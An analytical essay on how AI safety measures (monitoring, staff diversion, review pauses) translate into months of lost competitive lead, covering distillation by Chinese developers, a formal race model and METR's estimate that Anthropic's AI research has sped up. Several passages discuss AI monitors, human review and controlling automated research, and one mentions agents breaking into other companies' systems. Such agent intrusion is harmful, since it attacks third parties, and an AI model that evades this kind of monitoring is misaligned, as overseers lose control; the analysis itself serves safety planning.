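There are good reasons to expect k to be below 1. Researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's results, and a developer that has to give something up can start with its least promising projects. But if the safety work needs the people who understand the training system best, the developer may not get to choose, and the loss could be larger than the formula predicts. The loss could also be smaller if the staff come from outside research. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after incidents with its own models.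 That probably slowed its products more than its research.

Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. By the same formula, if OpenAI had paid for the work out of a fixed research budget, it would have given up between 4.8% and 16.7% of that budget. That is 0.6 to 2.0 months for each year of such spending at k = 1, and 0.3 to 1.0 months at k = 0.5. Leike noted that most of the cost doesn't depend on model size, so the same effort would be a smaller share of a larger project. He also expected developers to put more people on larger models, which would offset some of that saving.

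These are initial rates of loss, and they may not last if the diverted resource is growing. Suppose a developer's compute quadruples every year and it permanently gives a fifth of it to safety. It always has as much compute left for capability research as it had in total 1.9 months earlier. It therefore does at least as well as an identical developer that diverts nothing but started 1.9 months later, so its lag can't exceed 1.9 months. At k = 1, the lag initially grows by 2.4 months a year, then levels off.

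The limit is higher for staff, whose numbers usually grow more slowly. If a developer's research staff grows by 50% a year (an invented rate), the limit for giving up a fifth of them is 6.6 months. If the staff doesn't grow at all, the lag has no limit. The lag also has no limit in a true serial slowdown, such as a review that every experiment has to wait for, because extra chips don't shorten the wait. The argument also holds only if the developer keeps adding chips at the same pace, which it may be unable to do if it loses customers because it has fallen behind.

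Monitoring, for example, diverts compute from research. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of *inference* (running the model) because the model has to attempt each task before it can learn from the result. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors, though the overhead varies substantially between workloads. If monitored inference makes up half of a developer's research compute (an invented share), monitoring leaves the research itself with 91% of the compute it would otherwise have. At k = 1, the developer initially falls behind at a rate of 1.1 months a year. If compute quadruples every year, the total lag never exceeds 0.8 months.

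### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

So far, we have assumed that giving up a fifth of the research input means giving up a fifth of every input, including chips and researchers' time. Most safety measures use these inputs unevenly. Monitoring mainly uses chips, while investigating a strange result mainly takes researchers' time. The delay then depends on how well one input can replace the other.

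Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers, so more of one is useless without more of the other. If σ is above 1, more of one input can fairly easily make up for a shortage of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research in two ways and got opposite answers. When they treated total research compute as the input, σ was 2.58, so companies could easily replace compute with researchers' work. When they used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. Because σ can't be negative in this model, the second estimate is best read as zero or close to it.

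The difference comes from prices. Compute has become cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and wages have fallen as a share of what companies spend, which suggests that companies are using compute in place of researchers. But the largest models have grown so fast that an experiment near their size has become more expensive relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments anyway, which suggests that they couldn't use more researchers instead.

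To see what this means in months, suppose that compute C and researchers' labor L both equal 1 before the safety measure and matter equally. The combined research input is

(½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With σ at 2.58, ρ is 0.61. Giving up a fifth of the compute lowers the combined input to 0.90, so the developer loses 1.2 months a year at k = 1. With fixed proportions, the input falls to 0.80 and the developer loses 2.4 months a year. The table gives the rates for several diversions. In its last column, the developer has more researchers than it has chips to keep busy.

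| What the developer gives up | Months lost per year if inputs replace each other easily (σ = 2.58) | Fixed proportions, both inputs scarce | Fixed proportions, researchers to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of its compute | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| A fifth of its researchers | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| A fifth of both | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Half of its compute | 3.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If research needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, a developer that has already given up a fifth of its compute can move a fifth of its researchers to safety without further delay, because those researchers would have had no chips to work with. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, the same move adds another 1.2 months of delay a year. So it would be a mistake to add separate estimates of the delays from a monitoring system and a safety team without knowing which case applies.

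Companies' total compute has grown far faster than their research staff, and they still find uses for more of it, which is evidence against the view that research needs total compute and staff in fixed proportions. But this is only weak evidence about experiments near the size of the largest models. If a company expands its biggest training runs as fast as its total compute, the number of such experiments it can run stays about the same, so nobody has seen what happens when that number rises or falls a lot. Companies also pay top researchers very high salaries while those researchers ask for more compute, which suggests that both inputs still limit progress. A leader that gives up a fifth of its compute would probably lose between 1.2 and 2.4 months a year at first, and the higher figure is safer for planning.

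AI models that do research complicate this because they are labor that runs on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which research consists of many tasks. Only humans can do some of these tasks, while either human researchers or copies of an AI model can do the others. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of work on one limits the value of work on the rest.

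AI can become more efficient, so that each chip does more research, or more capable, so that fewer tasks are left to humans alone. If AI becomes only more efficient, the human-only tasks hold back research more and more, and moving a human researcher to safety delays the developer by a growing amount. If AI becomes more capable, there are fewer such tasks and that delay shrinks. But the model assumes that tasks are complements without testing this. It also leaves out compute for experiments, the resource that Whitfill and Wu found hardest to replace.

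### How much time alignment adds in total

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) skips all these conversions and estimates the total delay directly. He wrote that the careful project needs "at least 50% longer serial time to complete", or two years longer if that is less. The exact wording matters because people can easily mistake the estimate for a general rule that safety adds 50% to the length of a project.

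*Serial time* is time that a project can't save by doing more work in parallel, so the estimate leaves out work off the critical path. "At least" makes the estimate a lower limit, but only for what Yudkowsky considers the ordinary case. The two-year alternative applies when the reckless project would take more than four years. The careful project hurries wherever it can and needs only a better than 25% chance of success, so the extra time would not make it safe by most people's standards. The reckless project cuts every possible corner. A real rival that takes some precautions would be slower, so the leader would need a smaller lead.

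A project that takes 50% longer has an effective serial speed of two-thirds, so it loses four months for every year it runs.

Yudkowsky argues that strong demands for reliability normally add at least this much time in other fields. Besides the space probes and secure software mentioned earlier, he compares surgery on people with equally complex surgery on plants, where killing one plant in ten would be acceptable. AI projects also have a record of taking longer than people expect. He recalls that researchers once assigned the problem of computer vision to two undergraduates for a summer. In a planning experiment he cites, students' best-case and average-case forecasts were indistinguishable, and the actual results were usually slightly worse than their worst-case forecasts.

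He also lists delays specific to AI. A careful team can't know in advance which part of its system will come close to failing, so it has to strengthen every part. It may need a separate AI to inspect that system. It may refuse to run the system on rented computers or connect it to the internet. If a person has to approve each major action, the system can act no faster than that person can review. And when something unexpected happens, the team stops to find out why instead of trying patches until the system seems to work.

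Later experience suggests some objections to Yudkowsky's estimate. Developers would do much of this work anyway. A company whose agents break into other companies' systems will have to improve its security whether or not it cares about alignment, so only the difference between its precautions and its rivals' counts as a tax. Teams can also build an inspecting AI or a secure environment while the main model is still in training, then reuse it for the next model. The fall from nine months to three at OpenAI is evidence that reuse saves a lot of time, at least while the old methods still work.

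These objections are much weaker against the items on his list that make everything else wait. Nobody can investigate a surprising result before it happens, and people can't approve actions before they know what the system will propose.

OpenAI's measures in 2026 included several items from the list, such as AI systems that inspect other AI systems, training without internet access, and staff who have to respond to alerts. These seem to have taken less time than Yudkowsky's estimate implies. Working at two-thirds speed would have set OpenAI back about a month between July and the end of September. Its two pauses totaled at most 25 days, and some of its research continued throughout. But this is a weak test of his claim, because Yudkowsky was estimating what it would take to have a good chance of aligning a far more powerful system, and OpenAI, by its own account, is still working toward full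 safety cases for its present models.

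## When a month of delay costs more or less than a month of lead

The conversions so far compare a developer's progress with what it would have been without the alignment work. A lead also depends on rivals' progress. If a rival is also delayed by three months, the leader can be three months behind its own plan and still have its whole lead over that rival.

Suppose the leader and the follower normally progress at the same speed. The leader slows by a share s for T months, so s is 1 in a full pause and 0.2 at an effective serial speed of 0.8. The follower slows by a fraction f of that. In T months the leader makes (1 − s) × T months of normal progress and the follower makes (1 − f × s) × T, so the lead shrinks by

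s × (1 − f) × T

| What the follower does | f | Lead lost in a three-month full pause | Lead lost in a year at a 20% slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up by a fifth of the leader's slowdown | −0.2 | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Carries on as before | 0 | 3.0 months | 2.4 months |
| Slows half as much as the leader | 0.5 | 1.5 months | 1.2 months |
| Slows as much as the leader | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The condition that the delay must be shorter than the lead assumes that f, the fraction of the leader's delay that the follower also bears, is zero. With f at 0.5, a leader four months ahead could pause for eight months before the follower drew level. The fraction can be negative if the leader's customers or researchers move to the follower. The same correction applies to a fixed shift. If a compute overhead delays the leader by D months, the leader loses D × (1 − f) months of lead.

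### Followers that learn from the leader

According to Redwood Research, advances spread between AI companies through products, hires, conversations and hacking. When the leader slows down, followers have less to learn from it, so they slow down too. Kokotajlo thinks this effect is large. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published in August 2026, he argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China.

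But the follower doesn't slow down immediately. If a follower only copies, and is four months behind a leader that pauses for three months, the gap shrinks from four months of progress to one during the pause, because the follower is still copying the leader's earlier work. The follower runs out of material only four months after the pause began. It then makes no progress for three months while the leader, which has resumed work, restores the full gap. Over the whole period f is 1, but during the pause it is 0. A leader that needs its lead most at the end of the pause, perhaps because it is about to build a more dangerous system, can't count on the follower's later slowdown.

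The effect of a delay also depends on whether the leader slows training or release. Outsiders learn mostly from products, so a leader that keeps training new models but releases them later can hold back its followers without losing any time itself, though it loses sales. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions this as a limit on copying, since leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

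In the extreme case, the American companies slow down together, their model weights and algorithms are easy to steal, and China's own research is so slow that most of its progress comes from theft. Then f is close to 1, and an early slowdown uses up almost none of their lead. The American companies could move at the speed China would manage by itself and use the extra time to make their systems safe.

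But poor security also makes the lead less valuable. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on a lead that a rival could take overnight by stealing weights or copying algorithms, and that leading companies aren't on track to keep out state attackers. A leader with poor security therefore loses less of its lead with each month of delay, but has little lead to protect. As its security improves, the lead becomes more dependable and each month of delay uses up more of it. This is a reason to slow down early and spend some of the time on security.

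### How much Chinese developers depend on American ones

Most of the evidence about f concerns China. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through channels including smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, purchased training environments, and help from American models.

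The fraction f is probably smaller than the share of Chinese progress that comes from the United States, because some of that help would continue during an American slowdown. Smuggled chips and American models already on sale would be just as useful to Chinese developers if American research stopped.

Distillation is the best-documented of these routes. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company: more than 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. These figures are allegations, and they exclude any exchanges Anthropic failed to detect.

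In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together could have gathered 150–400 billion tokens through distillation. That was enough to matter, since Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage of training. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to affect its next model noticeably. Lambert didn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' training, and he doubted its effect would be easy to measure in months.

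The counts also don't match the companies' ranking on the ECI at the end of July 2026. DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges and Alibaba the most, but DeepSeek's model was slightly better than Alibaba's, and Moonshot was ahead of both. This isn't conclusive, because Alibaba's exchanges, which took place between late April and early June, may have come too late for any model before Qwen 3.8 Max. That model's release in August cut Alibaba's lag by two and a half months.

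Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold, which is roughly how far some Chinese companies are behind in compute. A follower that lost a threefold saving would need three times the compute. The formula for compute overheads converts that into a delay of about eight months if the follower's training compute grows fivefold a year, or about five months if its effective compute grows 15-fold. The American lead in July 2026 was four to five months, so the shorter delay would roughly double it and the longer one would nearly triple it, which seems too much. The guess relies partly on small models that learned from larger ones made by the same company, which has fuller access to the teacher model than a customer does.

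*Distillation* can also help a follower less than its volume suggests, depending on where it enters training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that answers copied from another model mainly get a model started on a new kind of problem. The big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that it could train a reasoning model without starting from such examples, though less efficiently. And if Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay Chinese experts to write the examples, as American companies already do with their own experts.

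Lambert came to a similar view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Kimi K3 came out. He thinks distillation has less effect as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. He also points out that Claude Fable 5, released five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, probably came too late to help train it. If so, a pause at Anthropic that delayed Fable 5 would not have delayed Kimi K3 through distillation.

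Others think Chinese developers depend on distillation much more. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls distillation essential to the rise of Chinese models and describes a deliberate effort to copy American models' step-by-step reasoning. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside others, such as better engineering and data.

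The documents are better evidence that distillation is common than that it is decisive. In one of the projects Reuters describes, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model, far less than the billions of tokens in Lambert's estimate. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions against the companies involved but acknowledge that the size of the transfer is unclear and disputed. They still expect the transfer to make China look more self-sufficient than it is.

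Ideas may spread more effectively than answers. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, and by January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had brought China within about 3 ECI points of the frontier, according to SCSP. In an older example from Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something is possible, and roughly how, saves a follower from searching in the wrong places. If the leader had found the idea later, the follower might well have been later too.

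Nobody has measured f. For a pause of a few months, a leader should probably assume that it is close to zero for Chinese developers, because they could still learn from existing American models and ideas. In a slowdown lasting a year or more, f could be substantial, especially if the slowdown also delays the next big idea. Cutting off distillation altogether is a separate measure that would have a one-time effect. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large technology firms. Moonshot, the closest Chinese follower in July, is independent.

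### Rivals with safety costs of their own

A rival may also slow down for its own reasons. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and Parrack writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for pacing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that investing in safety is no longer enough without such a slowdown. The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation, which could raise f for every company under the same law. A public call to slow down doesn't raise f until companies act on it, and voluntary promises often depend on what rivals do.

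A rival's slowdown reduces the lead lost to a delay only if it depends on the leader slowing too, for example through an agreement or a law. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 added up to at most 25 days. If Anthropic had paused for three months over the same period, it would have lost a little over two months of its lead over OpenAI. But without the pause it would have gained those 25 days, so pausing would still have left its lead three months shorter than not pausing.

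A careful developer may also lose less time than its plans suggest. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If slower work would have prevented those setbacks, a comparison that leaves them out of the faster path overstates the time lost to caution. This argument seems plausible for containment and monitoring, which address the failures behind OpenAI's pauses. It is less convincing for precautions against dangers that haven't yet caused an accident.

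### Losses that compound

So far, each lost month has stayed lost without causing further losses. It can cause them if a developer that is behind also progresses more slowly. Suppose every month of lag reduces a developer's speed by a share a. The lag then grows by that share each month, and a lag of D months becomes

D × (1 + a)^m

after m months. With a at 1% (an invented rate), a three-month lag grows to 3.4 months in a year. With a at 5%, it grows to 5.4 months in one year and 9.7 in two.

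This could happen in several ways. A weaker product brings in less revenue, which pays for fewer chips. Researchers may prefer to work where the best models and the most compute are. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power. A developer with weaker models also gets less help from them in building the next ones. Wildeford and Bearman stress this last effect. It also applies to followers, since one that closes the gap by copying starts its next round of research with stronger models.

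The record up to mid-2026 doesn't suggest that strong compounding was common among the leaders. If small leads had compounded, the early leaders should have pulled further ahead. But other companies caught up with OpenAI even after GPT-4 had led for a year. The gap between the United States and China fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November, according to SCSP. Meta is a possible counterexample, since its best model was level with the frontier in mid-2024 and seven months behind two years later. But Meta had plenty of money for chips throughout, so a lack of revenue doesn't explain its decline.

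Spillovers are the likely reason. The further a developer falls behind, the more it can copy, which works against compounding. Copying also protects a leader that pauses too long, because it can catch up the same way if it still has its chips and staff. Epoch AI notes that knowledge flows in both directions, since compute-rich companies read their rivals' papers and can study open models. Its staff also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

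Pauses in research also reduce revenue slowly, if at all. ChatGPT kept running during OpenAI's September pause, and customers had little reason to leave until a competitor released something clearly better. Revenue would fall sooner if the leader withdrew a product from sale. The help AI gives to AI research is a more serious concern. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from this help to be noticeable at most, but expected them to grow within a few years and perhaps widen the gap between companies with much compute and those with little.

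### A race model with a built-in exchange rate

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a leader would choose its level of safety if every team responded rationally to the others. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety p between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − p, wins. Its AI works with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p.

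A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e is the *enmity* between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the second team. Suppose Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5. The leader then chooses 0.6. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it has no reason to compete. If e were 1, the second team would gain nothing from the leader's success and would compete at any safety level above zero, so the leader's safety couldn't exceed its lead of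 0.3.

The formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, first for two teams with µ and e both equal to 1, then with one change at a time.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | µ raised to 2 | e lowered to 0.5 | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
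| No capabilities | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 83% |

Risk falls when differences in capability matter more than the advantage from cutting corners, and when teams dislike each other less. It usually rises with the number of teams, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also find, surprisingly, that teams take the least risk when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. By this logic, accurate public estimates of leads could make a close race more dangerous, although a team that learned it was far ahead would also know it had time to be careful.

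The score, c − p, assumes that each unit of safety takes away one unit of capability, an exchange rate that a real leader would have to find. µ sets how large the differences between teams are on that scale. To apply the model to a real lead, we have to know how many months of delay complete safety would require. If it requires 12 months and the leader is four months ahead, Δ is one-third and, with e at 1, the leader's chance of causing a disaster is two-thirds. If it requires six months, the same lead makes Δ two-thirds and the chance of disaster falls to one-third.

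The net-lead relation has a similar effect. If the follower slows half as much as the leader, a precaution that delays the leader by 12 months shortens its lead by only six months, and with e at 1, the chance of disaster is again one-third. In the model, however, one team's precautions never slow another. The model also assumes that half the delay provides half the safety, which is unlikely if a single unsolved problem can cause a disaster.

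The model also assumes that a team far behind stops taking risks because it knows exactly how dangerous they are. This makes the model too optimistic about long leads, because a real follower may doubt that the danger exists and so have no reason to hold back, however far behind it is.

### Where the lead came from

A lead can be worth more when it comes from a slower rival than when it comes from a faster leader, even if both leads are the same length. Suppose a leader and its rival are each two years from being able to build a dangerous system. The leader gains a six-month lead if the rival slows down by six months or if the leader speeds up by six months. But if the leader then spends the whole lead on safety, the first dangerous system arrives after two and a half years in the first case and after two in the second, so everyone working on safety gets six more months in the first case.

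A leader that speeds up may also speed up its followers by showing them what works, in which case its lead doesn't last. A month spent with models that are almost dangerous is worth more for safety than a month spent now, because researchers can test their methods on systems much like the ones that worry them. So the relevant lead is the one the leader will have at that point, and today's lead is only a rough guide to it. Even a joint slowdown can have a hidden drawback if chips keep piling up, because progress may be faster when it resumes.

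Parrack makes a similar distinction for the United States. He argues that its multiyear lead over China in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which matches the earlier formula for research input with k at about 0.5. At that ratio, the company could give up more than two-thirds of its research compute, or nearly half its speed, before its Chinese counterpart began to gain on it. A pause would use up the research lead but not the chips, so the company could rebuild its lead afterwards.

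But doing research 1.9 times as fast should have widened the American lead by almost a month every month, and it hasn't. In July 2026 the lead was only four to five months. Either spillovers have canceled the advantage or extra compute speeds up research less than Parrack thinks. He expects the advantage to grow as AI systems do more of the research, since a company with more chips can run more of them. Until the measured lead grows, a company would be unwise to assume it can quickly regain the months it gives up.

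## How faster AI progress changes the value of a month

Most of the conversions so far divide by a rate of progress taken from the last few years. If progress speeds up, a lead calculated at that rate will last fewer months than the calculation suggests. Faster progress would also shorten the delays caused by some safety costs, but not all of them.

Suppose a follower is 7 ECI points behind a leader that has been gaining 14 points a year. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, so its backward-looking lead is six months. If the follower now gains 28 points a year, it will reach the leader's present level in three months, although the capability gap is the same as before. If the follower covers the gap q times as fast as the leader did, then

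forward-looking lead = backward-looking lead / q

The measured lead also depends on which company has sped up. The table starts from the same 7-point gap and shows where the companies stand three months after one or both double their speed. The forward-looking lead assumes that the follower keeps its new speed.

| Who doubles its speed | Capability gap | Backward-looking lead | Forward-looking lead |
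|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.0 points | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Only the leader | 10.5 points | 6.0 months | 9.0 months |
| Both | 7.0 points | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Only the follower | 3.5 points | 3.0 months | 1.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, the backward-looking lead stays at six months for the next half year, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at the old speed. The gap in points doubles in that time. The backward-looking lead falls to three months whether both companies speed up or only the follower does, but if both do, the leader could pause for twice as long before the follower caught up. Anyone who tracks leads during an acceleration therefore needs to know the gap in points as well as in months.

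### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

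Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached its estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

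*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways and puts the new trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an old trend of about 15, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the public frontier. One point used to equal about three and a half weeks of progress and now equals less than two. Two unreleased models on the graph differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates. That difference equals three weeks of progress at the new pace and would have equaled nearly six at the old one.

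METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI's help with the research, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so he doesn't conclude that research output also rose eightfold. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model he tried implies that coding agents more than doubled research output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

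Doubling researchers' output may not double the speed of research, because experiments also need compute. Under the earlier formula for combining researchers' output with compute, the doubling raises the research input by 47% if researchers' work can easily replace compute, and not at all if research needs the two in fixed proportions.

### Whether rivals will speed up too

METR measured only Anthropic's speed, which isn't enough to work out its lead. If only Anthropic sped up, its actual lead over the other companies has been growing while the published lead stayed the same. If the others sped up as much, the lead will last half as long as it appears to.

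Some evidence suggests that followers have also sped up. The best Chinese score rose at about 9 points a year in the eight months before GLM-5.1, then at about 22 points a year in the 14 weeks up to Kimi K3. Claude Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of Kimi K3 at the end of July. A Chinese company would take seven months to reach Fable 5's level at the slower rate and less than three at the faster one. But 14 weeks is a short time, and one unusually good model could account for the faster rate.

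In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a simpler explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. Perhaps the same improvement in training reached OpenAI and Anthropic at different times. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up let it overtake the others for a while, and Anthropic's later one let it catch up.

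How long a lead lasts depends heavily on what caused the speed-up. Rivals can copy a training method, so a speed-up from one gives the leader an advantage only until they adopt it. If Anthropic is faster because its models help with research, the advantage could last longer, since rivals would need equally helpful models. METR's findings are compatible with a mix of the two causes, since they leave a role for other factors in late 2025.

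Anthropic's scores may also have jumped with its larger Mythos models. dprkay found that the data fit quite well with such a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. A one-time jump doesn't change how many months a point is worth afterwards, so if this is right, the conversions have changed by less than METR's figure implies. METR's own estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

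Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. If that information would accelerate them, followers' speed depends partly on how much the leader publishes about its own speed. METR adds that even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

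### What OpenAI's loss implies for leads

Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Loss is too loosely related to capability to convert this speedup into a change in lead time, but if followers' capabilities did speed up by the same factor, a six-month backward-looking lead would last 26 days.

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) includes some of the figures that Anthropic published in response. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3, with a loss of about 0.876 compared with about 0.902, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. Before 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. GPT-4.5 was therefore 14 months ahead of o3 by loss, if these losses are on the same scale, but ten months behind by capability, at 14 points a year.

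Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140, because reinforcement learning improved their capabilities without changing the loss. Loss also can't show how far one company is ahead of another, because each company measures it on its own code and only the slopes are comparable.

The ECI shows no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. In December, METR researchers hypothesised that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs, so a model that predicts text much better may gain less than expected on benchmarks (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

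The sevenfold figure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, perhaps because of the backlog of research that gw describes. OpenAI's next models may therefore start from a stronger base. The factor of about two on Anthropic's index is a better guide to how much the value of a lead has changed, and the sevenfold figure doesn't mean that anyone's lead is now worth a seventh of what it was.

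### Which safety costs become shorter delays

When progress speeds up, a developer recovers lost capability sooner. A loss of 2 ECI points takes 1.7 months to recover at 14 points a year, and about 0.9 months at 28. Faster progress also shortens the delay from a compute overhead if better algorithms help make up for it, but it doesn't shorten a month-long review.

The table compares these delays with the example's lead, which lasts six months at the old pace and three months when everyone moves twice as fast.

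| Safety cost | Delay at the old pace | Delay at twice the pace | Share of the lead at the old pace | Share at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more compute, made up with chips and better algorithms | 0.8 months | 0.4 months | 13% | 13% |
| Loss of 2 ECI points | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 29% | 29% |
| 20% more compute, made up with chips alone | 1.4 months | 1.4 months | 23% | 45% |
| One-month review that holds up training | 1.0 month | 1.0 month | 17% | 33% |

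In the first two rows, the delay and the lead shrink in proportion, so the delay takes up the same share of the lead as before. In the other two, only the lead shrinks, so that share doubles. The first row's baseline is 15-fold annual growth in effective compute. Since capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means 225-fold growth. If training compute still grows fivefold a year, algorithms and data must improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold. The third row matters because METR found that chips don't explain the speed-up, and a developer that can make up an overhead only with new chips gets no benefit from faster research. You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown at the same rate since 2024.

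Human review delays a developer more as the rest of its research speeds up. Suppose each round of research takes eight weeks of work that AI can speed up, followed by two weeks in which people check the results. The developer's effective serial speed is 8/10, or 0.8. If AI halves the time for the research work, the speed falls to 4/6, or 0.67. If AI cuts that time to a fifth, the speed falls to 1.6/3.6, or 0.44. Over a year, the same two-week check leaves the developer 2.4 months behind where it would be without the check in the first case, 4.0 months in the second, and 6.7 months in the third.

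The fivefold case matches the median guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which is about five years of progress at the old rate in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if the company goes as fast as it can. The essay calls its estimates speculative. It suggests that people might just barely control systems somewhat weaker than those it forecasts, with heavy auditing and delays to let people respond. In fields where each result builds on a long series of earlier ones, people couldn't keep up unless they deliberately slowed the work down.

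A developer can also let AI systems do some of the checking, as OpenAI does with its monitoring. The checking then uses compute instead of people's time, and it needs less compute as algorithms improve. But this works only for checks that people are willing to leave to an AI.

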